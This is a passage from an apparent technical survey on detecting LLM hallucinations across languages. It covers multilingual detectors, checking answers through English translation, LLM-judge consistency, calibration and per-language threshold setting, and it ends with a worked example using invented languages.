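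These figures are probably too good. Qwen2.5 answered 82% of the English questions correctly but only 3% of the Hindi ones, although the passage it was given contained the answer. Singh marked answers by counting the words they shared with the reference, so a correct answer in the wrong language or script would count as a hallucination. If that happened often, the detector may have learned to recognise the language of an answer rather than whether it was correct. The sample of correct answers was also tiny. Mistral got fewer than 1% right in Hinglish, at most 22 of 2,242.

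*MultiHaluDet* reports high scores in several languages as well. Its detector summarises the activations at 32 depths in the model and combines six classifiers. With Mistral-7B on a set of translated questions called HaluEval, the AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla (Bengali) and 0.79 in Amharic. The best earlier method reached only 0.62 in Amharic, but the new detector's margin over guessing, which scores 0.5, was still about 40% smaller in Amharic than in English.

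These scores measure something slightly different from those of Datta and colleagues, because the model reads a ready-made answer and the detector judges whether it is false. In the second test set, TriviaQA, the right answers come from the original answer key and the wrong ones from a small language model. The detector could partly be telling the answer key's style from the small model's, and translation would preserve much of that difference. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers trained the detector on English alone or on the translations too, so the results don't show whether a team needs training data in each language.

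### Detectors that read the text

Span classifiers give the best evidence in favour of a joint detector. Ul Islam and colleagues trained one on 30 languages and compared it with detectors trained on one language each. These are their F1 scores (in %) for finding the words that people had marked as wrong:

| | German | Chinese | Arabic | Russian | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector per language | 58.0 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
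| One detector for all 30 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 72.5 |

The joint detector scored between 4 and 7 points higher than the single-language detectors. The gap was larger when the detectors also had to classify the error. In Arabic, the single-language detector scored 7% on that task and the joint one scored 37%.

Here the joint detector beat separate ones, whereas Datta and colleagues found that joint training at best matched separate training. The results probably differ because the detectors have different starting points. A span classifier begins as a language model that already handles many languages, so training it on a wrong date in Turkish can help it detect wrong dates in Arabic. A small network that takes another model's activations as input starts with no such knowledge.

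The amount of training data may also matter. Each single-language detector trained on about 30,000 examples, and the joint detector trained on those examples in 30 languages. All the examples were translations of the same English set, so the other languages added no new facts or errors. But a bad translation in one language would have harmed the joint detector less than a single-language one.

A joint detector can still suit some languages better than others. Letting the classifier read in both directions improved results in German, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. In Chinese, the version that read only from left to right did better, at 62.2% against 58.7%, a difference that an average score across languages would hide.

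The comparison covers only high-resource languages. The Mu-SHROOM shared task, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), covered a wider range of languages and asked entrants to mark the hallucinated spans in each answer. According to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), the test set has 1,902 answers, with about 100 each in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi and about 150 in each of the other languages.

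The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If annotators mark 10 characters, a system marks 12, and 8 characters are in both sets, the IoU is 8/14, or 0.57. A second measure is whether the system is most confident about the characters that most annotators marked.

Systems that used one design across languages did well in SemEval-2025 Task 3. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) prompted one language model to find suspicious spans and three others to vote on them. Its system came first in Arabic and Basque, second in German, Swedish and Finnish, and third in Czech, Farsi and French. *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) used XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual model. Its system came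 second in Chinese and placed in the top ten in seven other languages.

A rank shows how a system did against its rivals, not how many errors it found, so the winner in Basque could have a lower score than the third-placed system in French. Absolute scores were moderate. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks answers against outside knowledge, and reports a high ranking with an average IoU of 0.53. With only 100 answers in a language, the margin of error on an average IoU could be as much as 10 points, so small differences between languages mean little.

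### Sharing a model or sharing training data

The evidence supports using one detector for all languages much more than it supports training that detector on labels from only one language. In both direct comparisons, detectors trained on several languages together matched or beat separate detectors for each language, and one detector is easier to maintain than 30. English labels alone were an unreliable substitute for labels in the target language, at least for detectors that read activations.

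Training labels in the language can come from translated data instead of annotators. Datta and colleagues used translated questions with known answers, and ul Islam and colleagues used translated examples with the errors already marked. Both methods are cheap, but they introduce translation errors into the training data, so the team still needs a smaller set of human labels to test the detector.

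For languages where even this isn't possible, the team can estimate the risk by leaving a labelled language out of training and testing the detector on it. Suppose the team has labelled answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and wants to add Marathi. It could train a detector without the Hindi answers and test it on them. Hindi is related to Marathi and uses the same script, so if the detector fails on Hindi, it will probably fail on Marathi too. If it works on Hindi, that is encouraging, but it may do worse on Marathi because the model has probably seen less Marathi than Hindi. The team could then use the detector provisionally in Marathi, alongside a repeated-answer method, and start labelling with the answers on which the two disagree.

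## Checking answers through English

Instead of training a detector for each language, a monitor can translate every answer into English and run an English detector on the result. How well this works depends on the quality of the translation. A monitor can also give the untranslated answer to an LLM judge, in which case the results depend on how well the judge understands the language.

### What translation does to an error

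A translation can preserve an error, repair it or create a new one. When the Hindi answer about Irion County is translated into English, the mistaken "Albemarle" stays in the text, so the English detector has a fair chance of catching it. But translation may correct a wrong term. If a Spanish answer calls a pull request a "solicitud de extracción", a good translator will recognise the phrase and write "pull request", leaving no error in the English text for the detector to find. Better translators will probably repair more of these mistakes.

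Names are a common source of new errors, as when "Future Shop" became the Hindi for "shop of the future". Some of the systems that Datta and colleagues tried also turned "Spectre" into the Hindi for "ghosts", and one spelled out the letters of "Rd" in "Kingston Rd" instead of writing "Road". Translation into English can also garble names. The name of the Indian newspaper Dainik Jagran means roughly "daily awakening". If a correct answer reaches the detector as "Daily Awakening", the detector will probably find no newspaper of that name.

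The researchers, who included native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, checked 600 of the final translations and judged about 90% correct. The lowest figure was 80%, for Hindi questions about official languages. Most of the errors were typos or variant spellings of names, which are less likely to affect a verdict than errors that change the meaning.

Researchers disagree about which kind of translator is safest. Datta and colleagues chose a language model, GPT-4o-mini, because it handled names better than the alternatives. *Poly-FEVER* (2025), a set of factual claims in 11 languages, used Google's translation service instead of a language model, which might add invented details. It also rejected DeepL, which had changed verb tenses and word order. Changing the tense can make a true claim false, as when "she was the minister" becomes "she is the minister".

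A monitor can check each translation before it checks the facts. *ORBIT* (2026) gives two LLM judges an English text and its translation. Its prompt tells them to accept natural paraphrase but reject a translation that omits important information, adds unsupported claims, changes facts or reverses the meaning. The same prompt would work for translations into English. It is least useful in languages that the judge reads badly, where translations are also likely to be worst.

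Even a fairly good translator can do a lot of damage to a monitor's precision. Suppose an English detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that translation repairs 10% of the errors and creates an error in 4% of the correct answers. If the detector treats the new errors like any others, then

recall = 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 5% = 72.5%

false-alarm rate = 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 80% = 8%

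If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, the monitor raises about 72 correct alarms and 72 false ones, so its precision is 50%. Without the translation step, precision would be 64%.

Translated English can also sound unnatural, which may affect a detector's results. *"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (2025) describes a multilingual hallucination detector trained on data translated into English. Its F1 scores for factual errors ranged from 0.26 to 0.60 across languages, which the developers blamed partly on inconsistent and unnatural phrasing. They translated only training data, so this is only indirect evidence about a monitor that translates live answers.

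### How much English helps

If translation were perfect, the benefit of checking a claim through English would be the difference between how well a model judges it in English and how well it does in the original language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judged each of 1,500 claims as true or false from memory, in English and in seven other languages. The average AUROC was about 0.87 in English and 0.82 in the others.

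The two smallest models account for most of that gap. Their AUROC was 0.12 and 0.13 higher in English, while the other six averaged only about 0.02 higher. Llama-3B scored 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic, so translating Arabic claims into English would help it a lot. For a large model, a few translation errors could cancel the benefit. All seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish) have plenty of text. English might help more in a language with less, such as Amharic, but translations from Amharic are also likely to be worse.

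Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, compared the two routes directly. They took 600 fact-checked claims from each of five language families and had models give each claim one of five labels, from "True" to "False", without any evidence. The models judged the original claim, their own English translation of it, and a version from Google Translate. These are GPT-4o's accuracy scores (in %). The last column, worked out from the study's label counts, is the score for giving every claim the most common label:

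| Language family | Original | Own translation | Google Translate | Same label every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 30.8 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Slavic | 33.2 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| Turkic | 26.5 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| Indo-Aryan | 25.0 | 30.0 | 26.2 | 34.8 |
| Kartvelian (Georgian) | 4.7 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 20.0 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that direct checking works better in high-resource languages and translation in low-resource ones. The last column shows why the study is weak evidence for either method. Translation only brought GPT-4o up to the level of guessing in Georgian. A score of 4.7% is so far below guessing that something probably went wrong with the Georgian prompts or with how the researchers read the replies. Llama 3.1 405B got no Georgian claims right. GPT-4o clearly beat the constant label only in the Turkic languages, where its three scores were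 within 3 points of one another.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares grading opinions in their original language with grading them after translation into English. Gemma 3 27B graded models' answers both ways on a five-point scale. The two sets of grades had similar distributions for high- and mid-resource languages and differed somewhat more for Zulu. Sets with similar distributions can still differ on individual answers, and the comparison doesn't show which set of Zulu grades was better.

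### Moving the activations instead of the text

Part of the gap that Ahmad and colleagues found comes from how a model uses what it knows. Llama-3B's verdicts on Arabic claims were close to guessing, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.87 on them. The researchers therefore shifted the activations towards English and left the text alone. Their method, RoSh, calculates

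new activation = (activation − mean for Arabic) × R + mean for English

where R is a rotation.

In their simplified example, the model bases its verdict on the first number in an activation. In English, that number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, it is 4 or 6 whether the claim is true or false, so the verdict is no better than chance. The second number does separate true Arabic claims from false ones, at 7 for true and 3 for false. For a true Arabic claim at (4, 7), subtracting the Arabic mean, (5, 5), gives (−1, 2), and rotating that a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 1). The English mean is zero, so no further shift is needed, and the claim is now where a true English claim would be.

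The researchers calculated the means and rotations from 750 claims available in both languages. RoSh raised Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic from 0.52 to 0.84 and closed 75% of the average gap between English and the other languages. It also reduced the share of claims that a model judged correctly in English but wrongly in another language, from 15.7% to 12.3%. Matching claims are much easier to get than labelled hallucinations, though the researchers used true-or-false labels to choose which layers to adjust. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it won't work with a judge that the operator can only use through a company's interface.

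### Whether judges are consistent across languages

An LLM judge that reads the original answer avoids translation errors, but its verdict may depend on the language. Fu and Liu (*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) tested five judges on parallel texts in 25 languages. Every answer was a reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the verdicts always agree across languages and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, and they conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output.

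Kappa can exaggerate the problem when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, two verdicts would agree by chance with probability E = p² + (1 − p)², and the actual agreement is E + kappa × (1 − E). Applying this to some of the results gives:

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
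| GPT-3.5, question answering | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in the table but the highest agreement. The acceptance rates are more useful to an operator because they show what share of correct answers the judge would flag. For GPT-4o, that share was 8% on question answering and 15% on mathematics. But the test contained no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would score perfectly.

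The study also found that judges usually agreed with their own English verdicts more often in European languages than in languages such as Arabic and Telugu. They were more consistent when they answered yes or no than when they graded from 1 to 5.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) included bad responses as well as good ones. Professional translators had translated the same pairs of responses into 22 languages besides English. Four prompted judges graded the responses from 1 to 5, and four reward models (models trained to score responses) scored them on their own scales. The prompted judges gave the same content 0.4 to 0.5 points more in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian or French. The reward models' scores rose steadily as the amount of web text in the language fell.

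One reward model accepted 23% of the safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian under the same threshold. For example, a bad response that accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.5 in English and was filtered out, but scored 3.6 in Ukrainian and passed. Yet the model ranked the better response first in both languages. Across the study, judges chose the better of two responses over 90% of the time, so developers who test a judge only on such comparisons will miss the bias.

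A monitor with such a judge would miss more bad answers in Hindi than in Italian. This matches what Ralethe and Buys found in South African languages, where models failed to flag false statements that they had flagged in English. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but language still affected the scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. The bias also appeared in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The responses covered chat, safety and reasoning, so the size of the bias may differ for factual errors.

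Judges that compare two answers have related problems. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of both. Changing the language reversed 10.7 to 14.4% of their preferences. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) found that when the two answers swapped places, a small Qwen judge gave the same verdict in only 63% of English cases and 48% of Swahili cases. That test used just ten reference answers per language, so the difference between the languages is uncertain.

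The evidence on whether judges favour English is mixed. Yin gave judges pairs of answers that were translations of each other. The judges mostly called a tie, but when they chose one, it was more often the Chinese answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred English answers to answers in other languages, whether or not the English answers were correct. An operator can avoid the issue by not comparing answers across languages, for example by not having a monitor generate its own English answer and ask a judge whether that or the Hindi answer is better.

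### Whether judges agree with people

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark covering 30 languages and compares model judges with human annotators. Outside translation, the judging part covered ten languages for open-ended writing and 14 for summaries of product and restaurant reviews. No outside team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran well-known models themselves. Judges and annotators followed the same instructions and graded outputs from 1 to 7.

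The table shows how often judges agreed with people about which of two models was better, and about which of two outputs for the same prompt was better or whether they were equal. The last column covers only faithfulness to the reviews:

| Judge | Ranking models, writing | Single outputs, writing | Ranking models, summaries | Single outputs, faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
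| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

As in the translation results, the large judges were good at ranking models but much worse at comparing individual outputs. The faithfulness column is the closest to hallucination monitoring, and even the best judge there, GPT-4.1, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs. It also gave perfect marks to almost every output from several models, and a threshold can't separate good outputs from bad ones if both get the top mark.

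The writing scores covered naturalness, coherence and whether the model followed instructions, so they don't measure truth. The human annotators who scored faithfulness didn't have to know all the languages of the reviews, so they read many of them in English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a translation left out a complaint about a restaurant, the annotator might have marked a faithful summary as wrong. The averages also don't show which languages the judges found hardest.

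Results are better for some tasks and languages. *LEXam* (2025) found that four judges' marks on law exam answers followed experts' marks closely in both English and German, with no significant difference between the two. German is a high-resource language, so this doesn't show how the judges would do in Swahili. GPT-4o was the most lenient judge, so replacing one judge with another can change the number of alarms even when the answers are the same.

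*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that judging an answer in several languages and taking a vote was an unstable way to correct the bias, and that on two of the test sets it did much worse than the original judge. Training the judge to give consistent verdicts worked better, but an operator can't do that with a closed model.

### Finding a reference that covers the answer

A judge that relies on memory may lack the fact it is checking, so a fact-checker needs documents, which are very unevenly spread between languages. *FactNet* (2026) links facts to evidence from a November 2025 copy of Wikipedia in 316 languages. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles hold 84.3% of that evidence, and the 151 languages with fewer than 10,000 hold 2.9%. On average, a language in the first group has about 60 times as much evidence as one in the second.

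The usual solution has been to check answers against English sources. *Multi-FAct* (2024) applied FActScore, which splits a text into single facts, to biographies in several languages. It translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia, which the researchers considered more reliable and complete. They also measured how much the score changed when they used Wikipedias in other languages as the reference, and found that the error depended on the length of the article. A short article leaves out many true facts, and FActScore doesn't distinguish those from claims that the article contradicts. Chataigner and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing English Wikipedia.

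English Wikipedia suited both studies because they used biographies, many of them of internationally known people. It would work less well for questions about local matters. Suppose a user asks in isiZulu which documents a small-town clinic requires, and the answer is wrong. An English translation preserves the error, but the detector may find no English page about the clinic, and the isiZulu Wikipedia probably won't cover it either. The most useful source may be the clinic's website or a notice from the municipality, so the operator has to collect such documents in advance.

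A monitor can search in both the user's language and English. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieving evidence across languages improved fact-checking on the collection their claims came from. The search should use both the original and translated names, because a search for "shop of the future" won't find a company whose name was translated that way. The monitor should also record "contradicted" and "not found" as separate results. Treating both as errors will raise many false alarms for answers in small languages, but ignoring "not found" will let through false claims about anything the documents don't cover.

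### When the English route is enough

Checking through English works best for plain facts that English sources cover well, in languages that translate reliably, as with the Hindi answer about Irion County. It also suits answers based on an operator's own English documents. If a manual gives a filter's replacement interval as six months and the Hindi answer gives it as six years, almost any translation will preserve the error, and the reference is already in English. Checking through English also makes more sense when the checker is a small model, since small models gained the most from English in the tests by Ahmad and colleagues.

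Some checks still have to use the original text, because translation hides a wrong script, dialect or language and can correct wrong terms. Software can check the script and search for glossary terms before the monitor translates anything.

A team can test this method in a new language with a bilingual reader and about 300 labelled answers (100 wrong and 200 correct). The reader compares each answer with its English translation and counts the errors that translation removed and the ones it added. If translation removes 10 of the 100 errors, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If it adds errors to 8 of the 200 correct answers, the margin is about 3 points. The reader should also record the type of each error. If nearly all the removed errors are wrong terms, the team can still use English to check facts and check terms against the glossary instead.

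## Setting thresholds and deciding which checks each language gets

A detector can do equally well on a test in two languages and still protect their users unequally. Suppose it has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% in both, and the monitor blocks every answer it flags. The model hallucinates in 20% of its answers in one language and in 70% in the other. For 1,000 answers in each:

| Share of answers with a hallucination | 20% | 70% |
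| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations blocked | 160 | 560 |
| Hallucinations passed | 40 | 140 |
| Correct answers blocked | 160 | 60 |
| Correct answers passed | 640 | 240 |
| All answers passed | 680 | 380 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 6% | 37% |

For a base rate b, a recall R and a false-alarm rate F, the last row is

share wrong = b(1 − R) / [b(1 − R) + (1 − b)(1 − F)]

To get from 37% down to 6% without more false alarms, the detector would need a recall of 98%, missing only 15 of the 700 hallucinations. Base rates can differ this much between languages. On Datta and colleagues' questions about capitals, 23% of answers were counted as wrong in English and 74% in Urdu, though string matching inflated the Urdu figure.

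Precision is misleading here. In the language with the lower base rate, 50% of alarms are correct, compared with 90% in the other. A team that judged the monitor by its precision would think it worked best in the language where users see the most wrong answers.

An overall average also hides the problem, because most traffic is usually in one language. Suppose 95% of a service's answers are in English, with a base rate of 20%, and 5% are in a language with a base rate of 70%. Of 100,000 answers, 66,500 reach users, and 4,500 of those are wrong. That error rate of 6.8% is barely above the 5.9% for English alone. Even if recall in the other language fell to 40%, overall recall would only drop from 80% to 74%.

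### One threshold in 51 languages

So far the detector has had the same recall and false-alarm rate in both languages. This is unlikely with a shared threshold, because scores often run higher in one language than in another. AUROC doesn't reveal such shifts, as the earlier example with German and Urdu scores showed.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that uses the same threshold for every language. It accepts a model's answer if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise sends the request to a person. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, read 1,000 short requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages and chose which of 59 things the user wanted. For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98 in English,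 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the monitor accepted only the English answer.

gpt-6-luna's monitor handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili requests and 27% of Javanese requests. For all three models, the share was lower in each of the other 50 languages than in English. Errors were rare among the requests handled automatically (at most 8.2% in any language), so the main problem was unnecessary referrals. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person even though the model had chosen correctly, compared with 22% in English.

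Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of this. When the researchers reweighted the results as if 75% of answers were correct in every language, English still led the average of the others by 7 to 9 points. Translating the requests out of English doesn't fully explain it either. In a separate test, native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests, and people translated them into English. Among requests that a model got right in both versions, the monitor's acceptance rate was 25 to 33 points higher for the English translation than for the original.

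These models were sorting requests rather than answering factual questions, but a hallucination monitor that relies on the model's confidence could have the same problem. If the model is overconfident in a language, the monitor will miss errors instead of raising false alarms.

### What calibration can and can't fix

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

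Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in over 100 languages. On exam questions with four options, which people had translated into 14 languages, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3 (12.1% and 13.7%), and Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English for all eight. Some of the results for LLaMA3 were:

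| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 61% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 50% | 10.5% | 0.71 |
| German | 44% | 25.8% | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 40% | 28.3% | 0.62 |
| Yoruba | 27% | 8.2% | 0.58 |

Yoruba has the lowest ECE after English, but its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model's confidence must have been similarly low. With an AUROC of 0.58, confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A team that ranked languages by ECE would trust this monitor more in Yoruba than in German, although it works less well in Yoruba.

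Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, adjusts a single number, the temperature, to make a model more or less confident overall. For Aya, a multilingual model that was overconfident in every language, using one temperature for all languages cut the average ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%. For LLaMA3, whose confidence was about right in English but mostly too low in other languages, the same approach raised the average ECE from 22.4% to 23.4%. A method that took confidence from different layers of the model for each language, then applied a separate temperature for each language, brought the ECE of both models below 5%. This method needs access to the model's internals and a small labelled set in each language.

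Calibration was also worse outside English when the models wrote their own answers. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, LLaMA3's ECE on open factual questions was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages.

Further training can also change a model's calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) studied instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, on two benchmarks with 29 and 42 languages. It found that tuning on data in high-resource languages could make models much more confident in low-resource ones with little or no gain in accuracy. A threshold that worked before such an update would then miss more errors. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced the problem without any data in low-resource languages.

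Recalibration usually can't help if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. For the seven main models, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Recalibrating each language separately cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

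Grimbly then measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, and recalibration didn't raise it. If the models' confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the same answers would have allowed about 51%. In the African languages, the confidence models stated in words was less well calibrated than their token probabilities. This wasn't the case in English, so a test in English wouldn't have revealed the problem.

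The low AUROC may not be entirely due to language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54, so confidence is a poor guide to correctness on hard questions in English too. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But models still got more of the African-language versions wrong, so difficulty may explain some of that remaining gap. A more accurate model might therefore help as much as a better detector.

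### Resetting the threshold

To set a threshold for one language, a team needs a random sample of answers that people have labelled as right or wrong. It runs the detector on them and counts how many of each it would flag at different thresholds. In this invented example, 150 of 500 answers are wrong and the shared threshold is 0.7:

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged (of 150) | Correct answers flagged (of 350) | Share of all answers flagged | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
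| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 60 | 7 | 13% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 28 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 49 | 34% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 135 | 105 | 48% | 6% |

If the team wants no more than 10% of passed answers to be wrong, a threshold of 0.4 seems to be enough. But that estimate comes from 331 passed answers, 30 of them wrong, so its margin of error is about 3 points. The true figure could be 12%, so a threshold of 0.3 is safer, although it flags more than twice as many correct answers.

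A threshold that just meets an error target on one sample can exceed it on new data, so it helps to leave some margin. Yao and colleagues set a threshold for each language so that at most 5% of the accepted requests in one half of their data were wrong. When they tested it on the other half, the error rate was above 5% about half the time. Very small samples can also produce a threshold that is too strict. In a smaller test with only 150 requests per language, split between setting and testing the threshold, gpt-6-luna's monitor accepted 76% of German requests at a threshold set on English, and 2% of those were wrong. At a threshold set on German, it accepted only 42%, and none of those were wrong. With few labels, it is probably better to start from the shared threshold and change it only if the labels clearly show that it fails.

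Separate thresholds also don't make the service equally good in every language. These are the shares of requests (in %) that the monitor could handle in the larger study, with each language's threshold set for 5% errors:

| | English | Average of the other 50 | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-6-luna | 58 | 41 | 10 (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81 | 63 | 29 (Burmese) |
| Perplexity Decider | 87 | 68 | 40 (Khmer) |

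The errors are now about equally common, but far more Javanese speakers have to wait for a person.

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers might instead give every language the same quota, such as checking the 15% of answers in each language with the most suspicious scores. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested quotas in a system that passed questions from a small model to a larger one when the small model's confidence was low. With the same confidence cut-off for every language, the system passed on half of all questions, but the rates for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu differed by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. Equal quotas removed these differences and changed average accuracy detectably in only two of nine comparisons, by less than 1 percentage point.

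Quotas need no labels in the language, but they work poorly for catching hallucinations when hallucination rates differ between languages. If half of the Urdu answers are wrong and the monitor flags 15% of all Urdu answers, it can catch at most 30% of the errors, however good the detector is.

### A procedure for each language

The order of the steps matters, because a new threshold is much cheaper than a new detector.

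1. Identify the language, dialect and script of each question and answer. Confusing two related languages may do little harm to a threshold. When the researchers behind *Beyond the Final Layer* deliberately gave some questions the wrong language label, their calibration method got only slightly worse. But an answer in the wrong dialect or script is an error in itself, so it needs its own check.
2. Estimate the base rate. Native speakers label a random sample of answers to real users' questions.
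3. Measure recall and the false-alarm rate at the shared threshold, and work out the share of passed answers that are wrong. If that share and the number of false alarms are both acceptable, keep the shared monitor.
4. If they aren't, try other thresholds. The detector ranks answers well enough if some threshold meets the error target and still passes enough answers for the service to be useful. No fixed AUROC can decide this, because the result also depends on the base rate.
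5. If no threshold works, add training data in the language, retrain the detector and return to step 3. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a small classifier trained on examples in all the languages had a much smaller gap between English and the rest than the commercial models, although it made more errors. If retraining fails too, the language model may simply be guessing, and it needs reference documents or a replacement.
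6. For specialised uses, add a glossary check even if the detector did well, because it may accept a wrong term in a sentence that is otherwise correct.
7. Have native speakers review a random sample of passed answers every month and after every change of model. They shouldn't see the detector's score, which could influence them.
8. Restrict the service if the team can't do any of this in a language. It could show text that people have written or translated, offer an answer in another language the user reads, or refuse questions where a mistake could do serious harm.

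Sometimes the monitor also needs to know which country the user is in, because an answer about what is legal can be correct for a Cantonese speaker in Canada and wrong for one in Hong Kong. In a joint test by national AI institutes, Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

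### Four invented languages

Suppose a software company runs a help chatbot and wants no more than 10% of the answers that reach users to be wrong. The languages and all the figures below are invented:

| | Norvic | Velari | Tamesh | Osuri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of answers with a hallucination | 8% | 40% | 40% | Unknown |
| Recall at the shared threshold | 80% | 35% | 35% | Unknown |
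| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 22% | Unknown |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | Unknown |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 2% | 30% | 36% | Unknown |

The company keeps the shared monitor for Norvic, a large language and its best-served one, because the monitor works well there. Reviewers then find that many of the answers that passed contain literal translations of menu item names, so users can't find those items on the screen. The detector passed these answers because the instructions were otherwise right. The company adds a glossary check for Norvic.

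In Velari the detector misses most errors but flags hardly any correct answers, so the company can lower the threshold. Doing so raises recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, and reduces the share of passed answers that are wrong to 8%. The monitor now holds back 480 of every 1,000 answers. Even a perfect detector would hold back 400, because that many are wrong, so the company also starts giving the model its Velari help pages to answer from.

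Recall in Tamesh is the same as in Velari, but the detector already flags 22% of correct answers. Raising recall to 90% would flag 82% of correct answers, and 27% of the few answers that passed would still be wrong. The company translates its training examples into Tamesh and retrains the detector. A threshold with 90% recall now flags 35% of correct answers, and 9% of passed answers are wrong. This barely meets the target, so the company reviews more passed answers in Tamesh than in the other languages.

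Osuri has few speakers online, and the company can't find anyone to label answers. Its software also mistakes many Osuri messages for Velari. An LLM judge might accept most of the Osuri answers, but without labels the company couldn't tell whether the judge was right. The company therefore turns off generated answers in Osuri and shows the few help pages that a volunteer has translated. If it later finds someone who can label Osuri answers, a rough test on about 250 of them would show whether the shared monitor is worth trying.

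### What developers and public testers do

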